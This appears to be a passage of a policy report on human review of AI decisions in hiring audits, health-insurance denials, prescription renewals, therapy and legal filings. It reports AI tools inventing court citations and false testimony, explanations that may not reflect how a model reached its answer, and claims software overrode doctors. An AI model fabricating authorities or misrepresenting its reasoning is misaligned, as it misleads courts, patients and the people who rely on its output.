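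The scope rule gives employers an incentive to claim that their recruiters exercise their own judgement, because the claim lets them avoid an independent audit and nobody checks whether it is true. Canada's directive has no such loophole.

The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit, citing DCWP's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance site RiskTemplate, DCWP had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. The sample is too small to estimate a citywide rate, and these were potential violations that nobody had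 proved. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so much of the difference must come from how carefully they looked.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve. Employers decided for themselves whether they needed an auditor, and the regulator seldom checked. Stricter credentials for auditors would not have fixed either failure.

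### Who pays the auditor and who checks the audit

Employers or software vendors normally pay for New York City's audits. The city disqualifies an auditor with a financial interest in the employer but does not appear to count the audit fee, and the scheme could hardly work if it did. Canada lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and manages it. Both approaches depend on auditors being able to be honest about the clients who pay them.

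The best test of that assumption is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants then cut their emissions.

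The researchers made all these changes together, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a denial was medically sound. Even so, the experiment gives strong reason to doubt that professional pride is enough to keep client-paid auditors honest. The insurer's board could copy most of the design at little cost by keeping a panel of reviewers, assigning them files at random, paying a flat fee per file and having a second reviewer review one file in ten again without seeing the first opinion.

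Peer review among auditors is a weaker safeguard. Until 2002, the largest American accounting firms reviewed each other's work under a system that their own profession ran. In January 2002, weeks after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Congress responded that year by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Two Canadian departments that review each other's systems would have the same reason to be lenient, because each would soon be reviewed by the other.

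AI auditing has no equivalent of that board, or of the medical boards that license doctors. Professional associations sell certificates in AI auditing, but no major jurisdiction appears to license AI auditors. Buyers therefore have trouble telling a careful auditor from a cheap one, and an employer that only wants a report for its website has little reason to pay for a careful audit.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, mapped the field of AI auditing by listing 438 people and 189 organisations, surveying 152 people and interviewing ten leading practitioners. They recommend mandatory independent audits against defined standards, disclosure of the main findings, a role for the people whom a system may harm, and a formal way to evaluate auditors, possibly including accreditation. Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, drew on auditing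 in finance, health and environmental regulation. They argue that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI companies to account, and that much depends on the surrounding institutions, including who gives auditors access, who oversees them and how reports of harm reach them.

Accreditation would help buyers, but it could also shut out useful critics. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial facial-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. No company had hired them, and they didn't need accreditation. If only accredited firms could test AI systems, it would be easier for companies to block such work. A sensible compromise is to require accreditation for legally mandated audits and protect unaccredited researchers who test systems on their own initiative.

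Other writers doubt that credentials are the main problem. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that vague audits can make harmful systems look respectable, and they want clear rules on what an audit must cover. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes audits modelled on financial auditing, in which the auditor checks an organisation against criteria that everyone knows beforehand. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, found that only some audit studies lead to the accountability their authors wanted.

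The sceptics are right that standards should come before accreditation. Without an agreed standard, an accredited auditor would still have to decide what counts as a failure, as New York's auditors do now, and a regulator could not easily prove that an audit was bad. For now, an organisation that hires an auditor should specify in the contract what the auditor will test and what result would count as a failure. It should also ask to see an earlier report and the names and experience of the people who will do the work.

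### Five candidates for the insurer

Suppose the tool recommends denying a California patient spinal fusion surgery, and five people are available to review the recommendation. The ratings below assume the insurer has not yet delegated authority to anyone new.

| Candidate | Competence | Licence | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical director paid on savings | Depends on her speciality | Yes | Poor | Yes |
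| Out-of-state spinal surgeon | Strong | Valid elsewhere, so the insurer must check | Good on a flat fee | None yet |
| Nurse on the insurer's staff | Can check the records, but not judge the operation | Yes, as a nurse | Fair, on a fixed salary | None to deny surgery |
| Machine-learning engineer | None for this case, strong for the tool | None | Good if she had no part in the tool | None |
| Retired spinal specialist | Strong, if up to date | Possibly lapsed | Good on a flat fee | None |

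Who qualifies depends on the definition. Under Anthropic's, the medical director would qualify if she knows spinal surgery. Under New York's, the retired specialist would qualify as an auditor of the whole tool, even if he has never calculated an impact ratio. On the loosest reading of the EU's Article 26, the engineer could oversee the denial once the insurer gave her authority and some training.

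The insurer can give a reviewer some of these properties much faster than others. It can delegate authority in a day and change a bonus scheme by the next financial year. A new licence may take months, and competence in spinal surgery takes more than a decade. So the insurer should select reviewers for competence first, then check their licences, and arrange the rest itself.

The qualified reviewer for this patient is therefore probably the surgeon, provided that her licence is valid for this purpose under California law and the insurer delegates the review to her in writing. The medical director can take over when the case falls within her speciality, but only after the insurer stops paying her for savings. To save the surgeon time, the nurse can collect missing records and compare them with the insurer's criteria, but she should pass any case that looks like a denial to a qualified reviewer.

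The engineer and the retired specialist are more useful working together to review the tool as a whole and the weekly sample of denials. The engineer can compare denial rates between groups of patients. The specialist can judge the spinal cases in the sample, but the insurer would need other specialists for the rest. His lapsed licence may matter less here because he gives an opinion on decisions somebody else has already made, though the insurer should confirm that the state does not treat such opinions as practising medicine.

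## Clinical decisions and health insurance

Whether the out-of-state surgeon may sign the spinal fusion denial depends on the patient's insurance. If the patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, federal rules accept a current, unrestricted licence from any US state. California law is less clear because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) does not specify where the clinician who issues a denial must be licensed, though the plan's medical director needs a California licence. The insurer should ask the state regulator before relying on the surgeon.

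### Denials and approvals under SB 1120

Under SB 1120, only competent, licensed clinicians may deny a request, but any of the plan's reviewing staff may approve one. The statute is less clear about whether software may approve a request with nobody involved. It forbids a tool to deny, delay or modify care and does not mention approval. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and approving spinal surgery is arguably such a determination. Allowing software to approve requests fits the rest of the section better, because a legislature that lets clerks approve them has little reason to forbid software to do so. On that reading, the fictional insurer's tool can release its 1,108 daily approvals.

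The ban on delay is easier to overlook. If the tool approves most requests within seconds and queues the rest for clinicians, a patient in the queue could argue that the software delayed her care. The insurer can weaken this argument by immediately assigning each queued file to a named clinician. Once the plan has the information it needs, a clinician must decide within five business days, or within 72 hours if waiting would endanger the patient.

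The statute also requires the tool to base its output on the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely on group data, and requires the insurer to review the tool's performance periodically. The tool must also not "directly or indirectly cause harm". No insurer can guarantee this, because any tool that influences thousands of decisions will eventually contribute to a bad one.

The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) restates these conditions for the insurers the department regulates. It adds that insurers receiving federal money, including premium subsidies, must continually look for and reduce the risk that a tool discriminates by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The guidance does not specify how long a clinician should spend on a file, or how an insurer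 can show that the clinician is competent to judge it.

These requirements apply only to denials for medical necessity. An insurer does not need a clinician under this section to refuse the same operation because the policy excludes it or a form is missing. A regulator inspecting a tool should therefore check whether denials for those other reasons rise after the insurer starts using it.

### The state laws that followed

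RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and six, including California, that already had them. Washington's new law took effect on 11 June, Iowa's on 1 July and Alabama's on 1 October. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law on 1 January 2028. All seven bar software from making the final decision to refuse coverage, but states differ on how much it may influence the clinician.

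The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that Arizona's 2025 law requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, and bars the insurer from relying solely on any other source. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Utah's law similarly requires independent medical judgement and forbids sole reliance on anyone else's recommendation, including an AI system's. Clinicians in either state may read the tool's recommendation as long as they also use their own judgement.

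Texas's 2025 law is stricter. The American Medical Association quotes it as forbidding an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". A doctor who agrees with the system's recommendation has arguably let it make part of the decision. The law still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection. California's statute contains a similar phrase, "in whole or in part", but there it describes how far a denial rests on medical necessity, not on software.

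Colorado has gone further than California on competence. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) requires the person who reviews a denial to be competent to judge both the clinical issues and the plan's terms of coverage. That makes it harder for an insurer to have a doctor review the medical part of a denial and leave the contractual part to software. Other states have added disclosure rules. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that Alabama insurers must disclose when they use AI in a review. Utah insurers will have to disclose it to the state Insurance Department and on their websites.

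Georgia's law expressly authorises insurers to automate tasks with AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), so lawmakers are not trying to ban the software altogether.

An insurer that works in several states could meet the strictest wording by letting its tool recommend only approvals. Every other request would go to a clinician without a recommendation. The tool would still have some influence, because the clinician would know it had not recommended approval, but she would have to find the reasons for a denial herself.

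### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage members depend on federal rules instead. If a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The rule does not require this review for full approvals. The reviewer must have "sufficient medical and other expertise", including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, according to FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, a copy of the regulation last updated in January 2025.

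The equivalent rule for certain integrated plans, which serve people with both Medicare and Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), is more specific. The reviewer needs expertise in a field of medicine "appropriate for the services at issue", according to the May 2025 text on CustomsMobile, which reprints federal regulations. The reviewer does not always need to have the same speciality as the treating doctor. An orthopaedic surgeon who mainly replaces hips could probably review a spinal fusion, but a dermatologist could not.

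Both wordings need checking against the official text. FindLaw's copy may be out of date, and *Medicare Prescription Drug Appeals & Grievances*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists new guidance from 6 July 2026 on these decisions and on appeals.

The integrated plans must meet a higher standard on appeal than in the first decision. The reviewer must have had no part in the first decision, must not work under anyone who did, and must have expertise in treating the patient's condition. Patients or their doctors appeal only about one in nine prior-authorisation denials, so most denials get only the first, less independent review.

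According to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, CMS also explained in February 2024 that plans may use algorithms to help decide coverage. A plan breaks the rules if its algorithm bases the decision on a larger dataset instead of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A plan therefore cannot end a patient's nursing home stay just because similar patients usually leave after 17 days.

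### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Two lawsuits concern whether clinicians really make these decisions. In one, against the large American health insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs accept that doctors issued the denials. But they allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's physicians used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to deny thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review".

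The best-known figure in the dispute comes from ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation. It reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, compared with 100,000 hours if each file had taken 20 minutes. If the figure is right, the doctors must have signed in batches, since nobody can read a medical record in a second. ProPublica's figures are based on internal company documents, and the court has not tested them.

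In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans. Whether PxDx is an algorithm would matter less under SB 1120, which covers an "algorithm, or other software tool". A doctor who signed after 1.2 seconds could not have considered everything that law requires.

The court has so far narrowed the Cigna case without deciding whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In March 2025 it dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. It rejected some claims as too late, and InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to complain about PxDx. A fourth plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation*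 (2026) of 12 August, and the remaining two still hope to represent a larger class. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), from 24 August, shows that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Cigna's witnesses will testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

In 2023, the families of two Medicare Advantage members who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the allegation that the companies used the tool to deny coverage in breach of the plaintiffs' insurance agreements. The families say the tool overrode doctors' decisions about post-acute care, such as a stay in a rehabilitation centre after hospital. UnitedHealth has said publicly that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage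 decisions.

In their original complaint, the families allege that insurers or judges reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The first figure is believable, given that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 81% of the prior-authorisation denials they reconsidered in 2024. But so few policyholders appeal that the reversal rate is almost no guide to the other denials. A reversal also doesn't prove that the software caused the denial. To prove that, the plaintiffs would need internal records showing how often staff departed from the tool's prediction and what happened to those who did.

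The plaintiffs may now get some of those records. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the March 2026 order granted their requests, at least in part, in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth had earlier asked to limit the first stage to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs, but the judge refused. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for class certification, when a judge decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. By 17 August the parties were arguing over a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). UnitedHealth wants to argue that the "filed-rate" doctrine, which protects regulator-approved prices, prevents members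 from claiming back part of their premiums.

The families' surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's coverage documents. These promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Such a promise gives members a contractual claim even where federal law displaces the state's rules on reviewers. The fictional insurer should have someone compare its policy documents with what its clinicians actually do with the 92 recommended denials a day.

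The closest thing to an official finding comes from a US Senate committee, which found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in post-acute care denials among the largest insurers, according to *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* by the insurance broker NFP. A committee can obtain company records, but it does not hear both sides as a trial court does, and its finding does not establish that any particular patient should have received more care.

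### When a doctor's software is a medical device

The doctor who requested the spinal fusion may have used software too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software if it counts as a medical device, but Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

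Software must meet four criteria to stay outside device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals from certain diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, as the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the statute, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

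Suppose a program suggests a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and shows the doctor which facts and guideline it used. The program would probably not be a device, because the doctor can check the reasoning. A program that reads the patient's spinal scan is a device no matter how clearly it shows its reasoning, because it fails the first criterion.

Software for urgent decisions can also count as a medical device, because a doctor with seconds to act cannot check its reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has moved this concern from the third criterion to the fourth without explaining when a decision counts as time-critical. An article in the National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. The FDA has become more relaxed about software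 that offers only one recommendation, and will not enforce device rules against it if a single recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt.

The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, so software can meet it even if doctors never open the page that explains a recommendation. An exempt program may reach the clinic without FDA review, which leaves the doctor as the main check on its advice. Only trials of clinicians working with AI can show how reliable that check is. Software built on a language model may also display an explanation that does not reflect how it produced the answer.

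The FDA's test does little for the fictional insurer's patients, because a tool that recommends whether to pay for an operation is not clearly meant to diagnose or treat anyone. The exclusion also covers only recommendations to health professionals, and Covington notes that the guidance does not discuss tools that advise patients directly.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has allowed AI to do more than advise. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the process, the patient visits a dedicated website and confirms her identity. A chatbot asks about her prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to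 a Doctronic doctor.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, TechTarget reports, and a licensed provider must have already prescribed the drug. The system may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription.

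Doctronic's software has no medical licence. Instead, the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as Doctronic follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. This is closer to an exemption than a delegation, and it leaves no individual clinician responsible for a renewal that the system issues alone.

Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes three phases over 12 months in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In the first, a physician reviews renewals for 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. In the second, licensed reviewers check every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician with a Utah licence. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot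 Program* gives the same numbers of patients. Fortune (2026) reported a different threshold, the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, with checks on 10% of interactions after that. With ten categories, physicians would review 2,500 renewals in advance rather than the renewals of 250 patients, so anyone copying the pilot should work from the contract.

The first five months of results appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. Of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed about 72 by itself, and physicians disagreed with six or seven of those. Some disagreements may have been trivial, such as a 60-day renewal when the doctor preferred 30. But the reviewing physicians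 worked for Doctronic, and if they saw the recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias would have pushed the agreement rate up. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

The pilot is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. This follows the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases to get an upper limit at 95% confidence. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people could use the service in its first year. At 20,000 patients, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 people harmed. If the review of the next 1,000 patients also found no harm, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

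Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah felt blindsided by the state's AI prescription renewal pilot, and that the licensing board asked the state to suspend it. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the state's AI office replied that physicians review every AI recommendation during the first phase. That answers the board's concern for now, but not for the second phase, when patients could take the drugs before anyone has checked the renewal.

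### Illinois's ban on AI therapists

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, passed in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy or psychotherapy and bars anyone from offering these services to the public through AI instead. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims and keep notes, but remains fully responsible for its output. The client must first agree in writing to the use and purpose of any tool that records or transcribes sessions for this work.

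Under the Act, AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation if the licensed professional reviews and approves it. But the professional may not let AI talk with clients therapeutically, detect their emotions or make independent therapeutic decisions, even if she reads every word afterwards. The Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025) said the bill barred therapists from using AI for treatment plans at all, but therapists should follow the enacted text.

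The Act's definition of therapeutic communication covers interactions "in a clinical or professional setting". A general chatbot that does not claim to offer therapy is therefore probably outside the Act, even if a user confides in it every night. A psychologist would break the law by giving her clients a supervised chatbot to use between sessions. The Act may well restrict most heavily the uses with the most professional oversight. Its list of licensed professionals also omits physicians, so it is unclear how the rules apply to psychiatrists.

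### Protecting patients or rationing care

Supporters of licence rules argue that a clinician knows things about the patient that software does not, and answers personally for mistakes. Senator Becker's office, which promoted SB 1120, warned that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history and needs. The Illinois sponsors compared an AI therapist with a person who pretends to be a doctor and diagnoses stomach pain. Patients usually cannot tell good treatment from bad until it is too late, so they need someone else to check a practitioner's competence beforehand. Licensing does this for people, but chatbots have no equivalent examination.

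The case against licence rules is that they limit how much care is available. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, says the Utah pilot deserves thoughtful analysis because patients struggle to get renewals where doctors are scarce, as in many rural areas. Doctronic says a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and waits three weeks for an appointment may be worse off than one who gets a renewal that a doctor might have questioned. The patient's alternative to AI may be no treatment, although supporters of strict rules often compare AI with a good clinician.

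Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. The California Medical Association, which backed SB 1120, represents doctors, and rules that reserve work for doctors protect their income. Doctronic wants to extend its system to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics in low-risk cases, and would profit from looser rules.

The rationing argument is weak against SB 1120 and similar laws, because they raise the cost of denying care but not of approving it. If the insurer could not find enough clinicians to review its 92 daily denials, the quickest solution would be to approve more requests. Premiums might then rise, and some patients would receive treatment of little value, but the shortage would not by itself justify refusing anyone an operation.

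The argument is much stronger against the Illinois Act, because reserving therapy for therapists does not help people who cannot find or afford one. Nobody has shown that AI therapy is safe enough to fill that gap, and a person in a suicidal crisis could die because of a bad reply. A better rule would keep the ban on unsupervised services but let licensed therapists supervise AI conversations in registered trials, with crisis cases going straight to a human.

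Prescription renewals are a more promising place to relax the rules, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the system can refer difficult cases. But a mistaken renewal is more dangerous than a mistaken insurance approval. A drug that used to suit a patient could harm her if her kidneys have failed since her last appointment, and a chatbot that relies on her answers may miss the change. Utah should not let Doctronic's system send out unreviewed renewals until outside reviewers have examined the cases in which the company's physicians disagreed.

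## Legal advice, court filings and legal sign-off

Some of the insurer's patients will sue, as Cigna and UnitedHealth members have done, and lawyers on either side may use AI to draft their filings. Lawyers review AI both by checking legal work it has drafted and by advising organisations on whether they may lawfully use a tool.

### Checking AI-drafted legal work

Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024, explains how the association's model rules apply to generative AI. It is advisory, because each state adopts and enforces its own rules for lawyers. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' input, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer may bill for time spent prompting the tool and checking its draft,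 but not for time the tool saved.

How much of an AI tool's work a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested it on some of a client's contracts by comparing its summaries with the originals, she may not have to read every remaining contract. The requirements for court filings are stricter. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

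A trademark case in New York, Flycatcher, shows that a second AI tool cannot take over a lawyer's duty to check citations. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the defendant's lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. The judge did not object to using AI for research and drafting, but she held that citing cases he had not read was enough to break Rule 11. Because he kept filing false citations after a warning, she entered default judgment against his client in February 2026. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Reading all 60 cases at ten minutes each would have taken him ten hours.

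A signature is also worthless if the signer has not seen the document. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One still contained the AI tool's remark that it had produced a "more coherent version of the text". Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found all three lawyers on a brief had violated conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The judge spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for the errors. That leniency is understandable, but a firm that sends its reviewer a brief an hour before the deadline has not left time for a proper review.

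The first prominent case of this kind was Mata v. Avianca in June 2023, in which lawyers had cited decisions that ChatGPT invented. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, tracks such cases worldwide in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, and leaves out most allegations. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

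The tracker shows 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline, but it may be smaller than it looks. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, 944 of the 2,334 cases are from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the tracker's total at 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin would have found about 230 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

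Lawyers are a minority of the people caught. Of the 50 latest entries in the copy of the database that Charlotin published in May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Three of those lawyers had used products from legal publishers. Another entry concerned an arbitrator in Québec. A court annulled his award because he had relied on authorities that did not exist. Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

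Specialist legal research tools reduce the risk of hallucination but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. They tested the tools in 2024, so current versions may do better. One American state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they cite them accurately.

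That leaves out two kinds of error. A real case may not support the argument, and a lawyer can find that out only by reading the case. The facts may also be false. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT generated false police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A reviewer should therefore also check every factual claim against the record.

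Clients often bear some of the consequences. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a Massachusetts insurance coverage dispute in which the judge removed the plaintiffs' lawyer for inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings, so his clients had to continue without him. The lawyer also had to pay the other side up to $10,000. Muyskens (2026) reports in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* that he apparently asked the judge to reconsider in November and failed.

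### Who may conduct a case

Even accurate legal work can be unlawful if nobody with the right licence is responsible for it. In England and Wales, only authorised people, such as solicitors, may "carry on the conduct of litigation" for a client. Doing so without authorisation is a crime and a contempt of court under the Legal Services Act 2007.

The Mazur case concerned how much an authorised person may delegate. A law firm was pursuing Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart for unpaid fees, and an employee without authorisation had handled the claim. In September 2025 the High Court held that such employees could support a solicitor but could not conduct litigation, even under supervision. According to Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*, this meant that routine delegation in law firms might be a criminal offence.

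The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 31 March 2026, and no further appeal appears to have followed. According to the summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing them and being responsible for them. When an employee performs the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, the solicitor, not the employee, is therefore carrying on the litigation, and she must supervise properly. In some circumstances she must approve a step before the employee takes it. For routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample of the employee's files may be enough.

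This reasoning depends on an authorised person being in charge. People who represent themselves may conduct their own cases but may not hand them to an unauthorised third party. An outsider may do mechanical jobs, such as delivering a claim form, but may not assume responsibility for the litigation. A company that sells litigation software directly to the public could be assuming that responsibility if its system chose the strategy and dealt with the court. This is an inference, because the judges were not ruling on software.

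The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has begun to apply the Mazur ruling to AI. It revised its supervision guidance on 12 June (SRA, 2026). According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, firms may use AI to help them supervise, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work. The reason, according to the SRA's *Misuse of AI*, is that AI has no legal personality.

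Under the SRA's *Effective supervision*, a supervisor needs enough expertise to understand the work, and firms should record their supervision arrangements and the reasons for them. A supervisor who checks only a sample of files should include some that the employee did not ask her to look at. For high-risk work, she may need some awareness of every file.

The SRA had already authorised a firm built around AI, Garfield.Law, whose approval it announced in May 2025. The firm uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. The system cannot propose case law, which prevents the most familiar kind of fabrication, invented cases, and it takes no step without the client's approval.

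Client approval prevents unwanted lawsuits, but solicitors have to catch the legal mistakes, because a plumber chasing an unpaid invoice cannot tell whether the claim form is right. If such a firm issues 500 claims a month and one in 50 has a serious error, a solicitor who reads 20 at random has only a one in three chance of seeing any of the ten bad claims. Sampling is reasonable for reminder letters, but a solicitor should approve each claim before the firm issues it, at least until the error rate is known to be much lower.

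### The access-to-justice objection

The strongest criticism of licence rules, which are meant to protect people from bad advice, is that they leave people with no advice at all. In American debt cases, fewer than one defendant in ten has a lawyer and more than 70% of cases end in default judgment, often because nobody answers the claim, according to 2020 research by the Pew Charitable Trusts.

Upsolve, a non-profit that helps people file for bankruptcy, wanted to train volunteers in New York to give free advice on answering debt-collection lawsuits with the courts' one-page form. The volunteers were not lawyers, so they risked prosecution for unauthorised practice of law. Upsolve sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, and in 2022 a federal judge blocked enforcement against the project on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated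 that order and sent the case back to the district court. It agreed that the rules restricted the volunteers' speech but held that they did so regardless of its content. The state therefore faces a less demanding test, which asks whether the rules serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Anyone planning a similar service would need to check whether the district court has since granted a new injunction, because without one the volunteers have no protection from prosecution.

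Defenders of licence rules reply that a bad adviser can cause someone to lose a valid defence, and that a client can complain to the bar about a lawyer but not about a volunteer. Software could repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer's work.

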